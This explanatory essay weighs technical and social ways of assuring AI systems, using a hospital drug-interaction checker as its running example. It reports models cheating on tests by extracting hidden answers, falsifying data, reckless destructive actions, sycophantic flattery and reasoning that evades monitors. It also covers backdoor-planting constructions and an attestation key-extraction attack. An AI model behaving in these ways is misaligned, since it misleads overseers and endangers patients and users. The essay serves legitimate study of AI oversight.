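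In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's own tests of Astra, the rate was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one of these tests. But because awareness was high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

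Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they were fake, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra. But models from other developers have called an environment fake and then attacked real systems, so an attack is still worrying even if the model believes the target is fake.

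Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with the replayed tasks. When another model had to choose between an original record and Astra's simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the original 42.6% of the time. The rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable, so the simulation was good but not perfect. OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor on only those tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, which suggests that its better record isn't explained by the test awareness that the models expressed. The comparison can't rule out awareness that neither model wrote down.

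### When a model cheats on a test

Even a realistic test needs a rule for what counts as success. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

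| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The last probably far overstates skill at software work, because finding the answer in a hidden file is a different skill. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, so data on long tasks was already scarce.

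METR still judged, from other test results and the general trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The cheating is perhaps the more useful finding for a hospital. If a model will break the rules of a test to get a good score, a hospital has reason to wonder what it would do when a manager asks it to clear every safety warning before an inspection.

### What has been proved about neural networks

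Engineers have proved that some neural networks behave as intended for every input of a certain kind. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove such results about neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The networks take in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and score five possible pieces of advice. For most of the networks, they proved roughly that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a certain range of distances.

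Each of these networks had only 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reluplex avoids checking most of them one by one, but the number it must check can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

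Engineers have since handled much larger networks by proving narrower claims. An annual competition for verification tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The usual claim is that the network will give one particular picture the same label if the pixels change by no more than a tiny amount. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover any other picture.

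Proofs are harder still for language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, proved lower limits on how accurately small, single-layer transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, could find the largest number in a short list. The researchers could write shorter proofs when they better understood how a transformer worked, but small unexplained errors added up and weakened the result. Some openly available language models now have around a trillion parameters, and nobody has a comparable proof about their general behaviour.

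The other problem is deciding what to prove, which faster computers wouldn't solve. Engineers can define a dangerous situation for an aircraft in terms of distance, speed and angle, but nobody knows how to write "safe" as a condition on everything a chatbot might say. A nurse trying to protect a patient and a poisoner may ask for the lethal dose of a sedative in the same words. Whether the answer is safe depends on facts outside the conversation, so any condition on the text alone will block some good answers or allow some dangerous ones.

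To get around this, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes adding a mathematical model of the world to the proof, so that engineers can specify which effects are unacceptable instead of which words are. This is reasonable for a system like a power grid, which engineers can already model well. For a general-purpose assistant, engineers would need a model of how people respond to what they read, and they would have to check that model by observation and experiment.

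A hospital can benefit from formal verification without proving anything about the AI. It could install a small, ordinary program that rejects any drug order above a maximum dose, whatever the AI recommends. An engineer could prove that no electronic order bypasses this program, and the proof would hold even if the AI tried to cause harm. The AI could still recommend the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

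### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. One of their simplest tools is a probe, which they use to look for a pattern in the numbers that correlates with a particular idea.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for evaluation awareness. They gave models pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the model's internal activations for the two prompts to get a direction. They could then score a new prompt by how far its activations pointed along this direction towards "test" or "real use".

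In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe at each model's best layer ranked a test prompt and a real one correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs gave no sign of awareness, and a strong internal signal made a mention of testing barely more likely. Someone who read only the outputs would have concluded that the models almost never noticed a test.

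The probe's results may overstate how well the models recognised that they were being tested. Test questions differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, so the probe could have been responding partly to those differences, and at some layers it did worse than chance. But the researchers found that pushing a model's internal numbers in the "test" direction could make it mention being tested more often. The direction is therefore connected to what the model writes, although only weakly in normal use.

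Researchers can also alter such a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. Mowshowitz's review of the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. This is better evidence than the model's own answers, because it shows what happens when the awareness is weaker. The finding also suggests that Anthropic's ordinary tests made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

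Interpretability can sometimes distinguish carelessness from deliberate wrongdoing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Internal analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line, which an observer could not have known from the outcome alone, such as a deleted file.

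Such evidence could help the hospital that had to choose between two models with identical test results, one sincere and one pretending. Suppose a probe flags 80% of pretending models and 10% of sincere ones. If the hospital initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model was pretending, and the probe didn't flag it, the hospital should lower its estimate to about 2.4%.

Researchers struggle to measure how often a probe catches pretenders because they have no supply of known ones. They can train some deliberately, and in 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes were very good at detecting when such models were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had built the bad behaviour into those models, and a model that learned to pretend on its own might represent its plans differently. If the real detection rate was 20% instead of 80%, the hospital's suspicion would fall only to about 9%.

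### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. People and other AI systems can read it for signs of misconduct. This takes far fewer resources than interpretability research, and it can reveal things that are hard to infer from a model's actions. It is easy to see that an agent has deleted a database, but if a model deliberately does bad work on a safety project, the work may look just like an honest failure unless the model's reasoning shows the intent.

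The method assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects the thinking that matters. OpenAI's earlier work on o3 shows how hard this is to confirm. In one test, an early version falsified records in 95.2% of runs, and its reasoning discussed grading or oversight in 54.9%. After further training, the figures fell to 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded.

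A model's written reasoning may also be getting less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. In tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also found that Astra could do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor only its actions to judge. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor but acknowledges that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

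Design choices could make this worse. Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times, so more of the work can happen in numbers that nobody can read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. Even if OpenAI is right, the experts' concern about other companies could still be valid.

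METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught ordinary cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI partly for not training the model to make its reasoning look better, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Seeing little misbehavior is therefore most reassuring when there is other evidence that the monitoring still works.

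### Showing which model is running

Before relying on any of this evidence, a hospital needs to know that the model answering its questions is the one that people tested. A developer could swap in a cheaper version or change the model without telling anyone. Attestation lets the hospital check:

1. A chip in the server holds a secret key that its manufacturer put there.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, which can include the model's parameters. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint.
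3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old record.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and compares the fingerprint with that of the tested model.

In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured how much the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slows down models with up to 70 billion parameters. It slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and the largest model hardly at all.

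The trusted base includes the chip, its manufacturer and the secrecy of the key. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract such keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with a stolen key could then forge the record. This is a serious weakness when the hospital suspects the company that owns the server, because that company has the physical access the attack requires.

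A zero-knowledge proof can show, without special hardware, that a particular model produced a particular output. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the model with those parameters produces that answer to the question asked. The hospital can check the proof quickly without learning anything about the parameters. A false proof would pass the check only if someone broke the underlying cryptography or found a mistake in the proof software.

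These proofs are still slow to produce for large models. zkGPT (2025) reports proving a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. zkLLM (2024) reports taking just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Running a model of that size without a proof takes well under a second on a modern chip. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model ten times larger would need about two and a half hours. A hospital might accept that delay when investigating a disputed death, but it couldn't wait that long to fill each prescription.

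Both methods would also alert the hospital to an update, because a new version needs a new fingerprint or commitment.

Neither method shows that the answer is true or that the model is good. If the developer's model made a fatal mistake about two drugs, a perfect proof would show only that the mistake came from that model. If the hospital had tested the pretender, both methods would confirm that it was still getting that same model.

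### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Inspecting a model also has a theoretical limit, at least when the person who trained it is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The company wants to be able to secretly get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

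They proved that the company could hide such a backdoor in two ways. One works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless an application carries a valid signature in its smallest details. If the bank can only test the model by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, it has no practical way to find even one application on which the model differs from one without the backdoor.

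The other way works even if the bank can examine the entire model and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method, but tampers with the random numbers that start the training. To tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

These results assume that the trainer is malicious and that the cryptographic problems really are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result only for certain simple networks, including networks with one hidden layer. They didn't prove that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from full inspection, and they didn't find a backdoor in any existing model. But no inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model unless it breaks the cryptography.

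Proving that the training was honest would help only partly. The company would have to prove both that it had followed the agreed steps and that its random numbers were genuinely random. This might work if the bank had chosen the training method and was only buying computing power. It is much harder if the bank relies on the company's expertise, as most customers of AI developers do.

A different, later remedy is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate the idea with a faulty adding program.

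Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last three digits, but gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random. To find 412 + 305 without asking for it directly, you pick a random number, say 678, and ask for 412 + 678 and 305 − 678. The correct three-digit answers are 090 and 627, and you then ask the program to add those, which should give 717. All three questions look random, so an attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 412 + 305 would gain nothing. Each attempt has about a 61% chance of getting all three answers right. If you make 101 attempts with new random numbers and take the most common result, the chance of error is at most about 1%.

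This works because sums are related, so you can work out the answer to one from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for prediction tasks where the true answers are close to one of a few kinds of mathematical function, such as linear functions and polynomials. They call their evidence preliminary. The right advice for a patient on six medicines almost certainly doesn't follow a simple formula, so a hospital couldn't clean its chatbot this way.

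Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a limit on attackers who can't control the training and can only slip in examples with bad labels. The model learns such a backdoor from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples and the same training method could learn it too. The attacker therefore can't make the backdoor cryptographically hard to recover. But the defender first has to get examples of inputs that trigger it, which may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't apply to the 2022 constructions, because they don't rely on bad labels.

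### Assurance or trust

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a stated claim is true. They may write an assurance case, which sets out the claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect them. In the hospital's assurance case, the claim might be that the checker misses a dangerous combination in fewer than 1 in 1,000 prescriptions. The evidence would be 3,000 trials without a miss and an attestation that the same version is now running. The assumptions would be that the trials resembled the hospital's own prescriptions, that the model didn't behave differently because it detected it was being tested, and that nobody had stolen the chip's key.

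If trust requires goodwill or commitment, "assurance" describes these methods better than "trust", because none of them measures goodwill or commitment. A probe might reveal that a model knew it was breaking a rule, but that would not show that it cares about a patient. If trust is a risk assessment, the difference is smaller, because a good assurance case is a good reason to trust the checker.

"Assurance" can also mislead, since many people hear it as a promise that nothing will go wrong. The term is safest when the speaker states the claim and its assumptions. A hospital that says only that it has "assurance about the AI" tells its patients almost nothing. Patients could question the claim if the hospital said which version it tested, on what, and how often.

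An assurance case also leaves some need for trust between people. The hospital can test its prescriptions and check the fingerprint, but it can't examine the chip factory or read the developer's internal messages. It still has to decide whether to trust the developer to report any fault its engineers find that the 3,000 trials missed.

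## What social mechanisms can deliver

Social mechanisms, such as reputation, professional norms, disclosure by insiders and public confidence, work through what people think of one another. A developer that finds a fault in its drug-interaction checker may report it because the law requires it, but it may also do so because hospitals would stop buying from a company that hid a fault, or because its engineers would be ashamed to stay quiet and one of them might call a journalist.

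In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) lists four things that get people to behave in a trustworthy way: morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technologies. He thinks morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, such as trust in a friend, while laws and technologies support social trust, which lets people depend on strangers. A friend might take a parcel across town for you, but a global delivery company can't rely on friendship because most of its customers and workers are strangers to each other.

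Schneier thinks laws and technologies scale better than morals and reputation, but his own example of Uber suggests that reputation can scale too. A passenger gets into a stranger's car partly because the company tracks the journey and partly because drivers and passengers rate each other. The app combines the opinions of hundreds of earlier passengers who never met. Whether customers' opinions can constrain an AI company in the same way depends on what those customers can see and do.

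### Whether reputation works for AI products

Reputation keeps a seller honest under three conditions: customers come back or talk to other customers, they can tell good work from bad, and the seller cannot escape a bad reputation by changing its name.

Paul Resnick and colleagues measured the value of a seller's reputation in an eBay experiment published in 2006. An established seller offered matching batches of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for those sold under the established name. A seller who damages his reputation risks losing that premium. In a smaller experiment, one or two bad reviews did not detectably change what buyers would pay new sellers, who had little reputation to damage.

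AI companies often have repeat customers, such as people who use chatbots daily, and hospitals tell each other about their experiences with software. But many of the people an AI system affects aren't its customers. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) points out that most members of the public are subject to AI without choosing it. Someone who applies for benefits can't take her claim to an office with better software, and may not know that software had any part in the decision. Knowles and Richards conclude that public distrust won't create market pressure on companies to improve. It might still do so indirectly, if the benefits office cares what claimants think and can change suppliers.

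Users notice when a chatbot is slow or rude, but false answers are harder to spot because a plausible one looks like a true one. When a drug-interaction checker misses a dangerous combination, it shows no warning, so the pharmacist sees no error to report. One absurd answer that thousands of people share online may hurt a developer more than a steady 2% error rate that nobody notices.

Suppose the developer could save $1 million by quietly moving its customers to a cheaper and less accurate model, but would lose $20 million in business if they found out. The switch is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 5%. If a restaurant quietly switched to cheaper and worse ingredients, its customers would probably complain within a week.

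A company's name usually outlasts its models, so the company has a reason to protect that name. But the product can change while the name stays the same, and a silent update makes both users' opinions and earlier test results out of date. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) note in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that updates to systems based on language models are less transparent than updates to ordinary software. They want users to be able to go back to the last stable version if an update introduces errors.

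Sometimes one name covers two different versions of a model even at launch. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Those votes were for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released for anyone to download came 32nd when the site tested it.

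### When users prefer flattery

Ratings and votes are useful only if people approve of answers because the answers are good. Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, show that people can approve of answers for other reasons.

In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 AI models and human advisers responded to people asking for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than the humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, in which they varied whether the AI was sycophantic. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response to it, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

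People who got the flattering responses became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer relying on user ratings would conclude that the flattering model was better.

On average, the flattered participants came away more convinced than the others that they were in the right. Personal disputes may have no correct answer, but the researchers assigned the flattery at random, so there is no reason to think that the people who received it were in the right more often.

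Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about subjects such as gun control. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, and came away with more extreme views and more certainty. They also thought the chatbots that challenged them were very biased and the agreeable ones were unbiased, even though the agreeable ones had presented the facts one-sidedly. If these users had rated each chatbot for fairness, their ratings would have misled anyone who read them.

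Neither set of experiments followed people for long. Someone who loses a friend after taking a chatbot's advice might trust the chatbot less, but only if she realised the advice was to blame.

OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised even users' bad ideas. According to the company's later account, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it had done well in trials with users. It had also begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which it thought had weakened its existing protection against sycophancy.

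Within days, people were posting ridiculous examples online and OpenAI had withdrawn the update. So reputation worked quickly once the fault was obvious. A slightly less flattering model might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

Schneier expects people to make this kind of mistake more often as AI becomes more conversational. He argues that people will treat a chatbot as a friend when it is a service, and that companies will profit from the confusion. He calls such a service a "double agent" because it seems to work for the user while secretly working for its owner. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it suits the user or because the hotel paid the developer, and a friendly manner makes the payment harder to suspect. Friendliness is weaker evidence of goodwill in a chatbot than in a neighbour who has nothing to sell, because it may only reflect what the developer trained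 the chatbot to do.

### Professional norms

A professional is supposed to meet a standard even when the customer would prefer something else. A good pharmacist won't dispense a dangerous combination of drugs to a patient who begs for it, and her colleagues would think less of her if she did. She could also lose her licence, but if she has internalized the norm, she will refuse even when no inspector would find out.

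The engineers who build the checker work under weaker norms. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, has a code of ethics, but people can write software without joining. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the ACM's code. This instruction had no observable effect on their decisions.

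The experiment suggests that a company achieves little by just publishing a code of ethics. It doesn't show that professional norms are useless, because spending a few minutes with a code is very different from spending years among colleagues who take it seriously.

Amugongo and colleagues think AI development needs people with integrity, meaning people who do what is right even when the law doesn't require it. They argue that laws are hard to enforce against conduct the public can't see, and that the companies behind the most widely used language models are often the only ones who know how those models work. If an engineer finds that the checker misses a deadly combination, she and a few colleagues may be the only people who know.

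### What insiders can reveal

An auditor sees the records a company keeps and the systems it discloses. An employee may also know about a warning her manager told her not to write down, or a test the company cancelled because it expected a bad result.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees' knowledge helps bring wrongdoing to light. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors, who had a legal right to inspect the accounts, and 7% for the US financial markets regulator. These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, and an AI company can create serious risks without committing fraud.

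In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control very capable AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share. It took insiders to say whether the company had kept its public promise. An outside evaluator testing OpenAI's models would have had no reason to ask whether the team had received the computing power.

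People who speak up often suffer for it. In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have been fired, pressured to leave or given significantly different responsibilities. Financial rewards can offset some of the risk. US law can give people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Such rewards are especially relevant in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

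In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, described further obstacles to raising concerns in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them well enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

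The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. It also asked them not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories had reason to fear retaliation. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report.

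California has since adopted part of the letter's proposals. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models may not retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that a drug checker was missing warnings would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

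Insiders can also be wrong. An employee may see only part of a project or have a grudge against her manager, and she may be unable to publish the evidence without breaking the law. Outsiders then have to judge her claims on limited evidence.

A company can also share its own mistakes, but reputation may discourage it from doing so, because a developer that reports ten faults looks worse than a competitor that hides twenty. American aviation reduces this problem by keeping reports confidential. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of near misses and errors from pilots and others in the industry, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Pilots can then learn from each other's mistakes without anyone being shamed. AI developers could set up something similar. Confidentiality would suit near misses better than injuries,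 because people harmed by a fault need to find out who was responsible.

### Whether governments should try to raise public trust

Most people will never read an incident report or an audit. Knowles and Richards argue that they don't need to, because people can trust a system of rules without assessing each product. They call this trusting "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them, rather than any one company.

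They borrow three requirements for such trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. The institution must uphold shared values by punishing those who break its rules. Somebody must have the power to enforce them. And people need signs they can recognise, as a patient recognises a doctor's white coat. For the drug-interaction checker, the sign might be a certificate, which would mean something if expert auditors had examined the product's documentation and a regulator could take the certificate away.

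On this view, a regulator should tell the public when it withdraws a harmful product, because this shows that the rules work. A company that boasts about a certificate it made itself suggests that they don't. Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how an AI system works would also reduce trust, because it would imply that people have to judge the system for themselves, when they should be able to leave that to the auditors. Knowles and Richards would still let people challenge a system's decisions in court.

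Their account is an argument from sociological theory, and surveys give it mixed support. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figure was 89% in India, which had no law specifically about AI, and 22% in Greece, where the European Union's AI Act had begun to apply.

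So people's confidence in AI regulation doesn't depend only on how much of it there is. Knowles and Richards could reply that people haven't yet seen much from a law that has only begun to apply. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people who trust their government in general also trust it with AI. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, connect trust in AI to trust in politicians, the media and universities, and conclude that policymakers must first restore trust in democratic institutions. If they are right, the public could remain distrustful even if a regulator did excellent work on AI.

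Others doubt that governments should pursue public trust at all. In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) examined over 100 academic papers, government strategies and other publications about AI and society. They found that writers increasingly treated trust as a resource to extract, because AI systems need data and people share more with a service they trust. Some of these writers paid little attention to whether the systems deserved trust. Krüger and Wilson chose their sample selectively and don't claim it represents the whole debate. But *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* similarly describes computer scientists building AI in ways they hope will win trust and so increase its use.

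Giacomo Zanotti, who had earlier defended the phrase "trustworthy AI", argued in 2025 that AI systems should be trustworthy but that getting people to trust them shouldn't be the goal. OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* sets out his three reasons:

1. Trust depends on many contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with whether a system deserves it.
2. Some common ways of encouraging trust are ethically questionable.
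3. Trust can lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are significant and often unknown.

The sycophancy experiments support the first two points. Flattery raised trust without improving the advice, and a company that used it to gain trust would be manipulating its users.

The point about monitoring has a limit, because a hospital that never reduced its checks would gain little from the checker. Zanotti's argument works best as advice to developers and governments to improve systems and let people see the evidence, so that any rise in trust is what O'Neill called "intelligently placed".

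### Healthy distrust and its costs

Some researchers go further and say that people should cultivate a certain amount of distrust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer whose software predicts how likely a customer is to fall ill. The insurer uses the prediction to raise the customer's premium or refuse to cover her. Independent agencies have certified the software, and it meets every requirement.

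The customer could still reasonably distrust the insurer's software. The insurer would make more money if the software overestimated her risk, which gives her reason to be suspicious even if it doesn't. She also can't see how it reached her score, and she might think that no machine should make such a decision. Better software wouldn't answer that last objection, which is to automating the decision at all.

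Paaßen and colleagues also reject the idea that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. A person can trust a system with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it with anything else. A pharmacist might trust the checker's warnings about adults but look up every newborn's dose herself. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) similarly argues that researchers should measure trust and distrust separately, and that some distrust helps people avoid both relying on AI too much and failing to use it when they should.

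Distrust could make people use AI more if it is specific. A pharmacist who knows exactly where a system tends to fail can use it freely elsewhere, whereas one who has only a vague sense that AI is unreliable may avoid it altogether.

Vague distrust of AI can do harm. Krüger and Wilson quote a 2018 report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who advised the French government, as a typical example of treating distrust as an obstacle. Villani warned that widespread public distrust of AI could hold back its development and "all the benefits it could bring". Those benefits can be large. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with over 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two radiologists. They also had 44% fewer readings to do, and false alarms didn't increase significantly. If women avoided such a programme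 because they had heard that chatbots make things up, some would find their cancers later.

The insurer gains when its software overestimates a customer's risk. The programme that screens women in Sweden has no comparable reason to want wrong results, and researchers had tested its AI against the existing practice. People with a healthy distrust take such differences into account instead of distrusting both systems equally because both use AI.

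### Duties on both sides

The insurer's customer also has no say in how the company uses her score. On relational accounts, which treat trust as a relationship that people have to build and maintain, this is part of what makes her distrust reasonable. A developer whose product passes every test can still have no such relationship with the people the product affects.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell develop an account of this kind from Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that people become full persons through their relationships with others. They argue that the usual frameworks, such as the European guidelines, favour the views of developers and institutions over those of users and communities. They want communities to vet AI systems and to give collective consent alongside individual consent.

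Developers should be honest about what a system can do and why they designed it as they did, and communities should act with goodwill and be open about what they need. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) summarises the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso's view that these mutual duties make the trusted party as vulnerable as the one who trusts. AI companies today are rarely as vulnerable as their users, since a patient may lose her health when the company might lose one sale.

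Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that helps doctors to prescribe antibiotics:

1. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers agree on a goal, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without worse results for patients.
2. They decide together which data to use, and patients can refuse to let anyone reuse their records without losing out.
3. They design the system's explanations together and define what would count as success. They also watch for side effects, such as doctors ignoring warnings because there are too many.
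4. After the system comes into use, a committee that represents all of them reviews its performance.

This process could find problems that an ordinary test would miss. If pharmacists had helped define success for the sponsored checker, one of them might well have asked how it ordered its suggestions. But the example is a proposal, so it is not yet evidence that patients would get better prescriptions.

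Even if the process works as planned, somebody has to decide who speaks for a community, and its leaders may not represent its poorer or less popular members. Collective consent could also pressure individuals who disagree, although Amugongo and colleagues insist on respect for each person's dignity. And a hospital can hold workshops about its own software, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users serves many communities. Schneier's proposal for public AI models might help. Universities, nonprofits or governments would build these models and be politically accountable for them, so people could influence the models as citizens as well as customers.

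Ewuoso's account, as the 2025 paper describes it, also raises a question about competence. On this account, someone who trusts doesn't have to be certain of the other party's abilities, only to believe that the other party will act in their best interests and try to do what they expect. This is a humane way to treat a friend or a new colleague, who may do better because you gave them a chance, but it would be dangerous to choose a drug-interaction checker this way. A developer might consult every patient in the district, listen carefully and still sell a checker that misses a fatal combination.

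## Whether the mechanisms reinforce or replace one another

A developer who consults every patient in a district still needs someone to test the checker, so a hospital would want both consultation and testing. Other mechanisms overlap, so a hospital that tests every update itself has less need to know the developer's reputation. Before paying for a second mechanism, a hospital or government should ask how much it would add to the first.

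### Complements and substitutes

Economists have an exact way to put this question. Write V(*a*, *b*) for the value of having two mechanisms, where *a* is 1 if the first is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* does the same for the second. The mechanisms are complements if:

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0)

Two mechanisms are substitutes if the first adds less when the second is already in place than it adds alone.

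Suppose a drug-interaction checker and a second pharmacist can each stop a dangerous prescription, each misses 10% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, all reach patients with neither safeguard in place, 100 with one, and 10 with both. The two are substitutes because the first stops 900 prescriptions and adding the second stops only 90 more. The second is still worth having if it costs less than the harm to those 90 patients.

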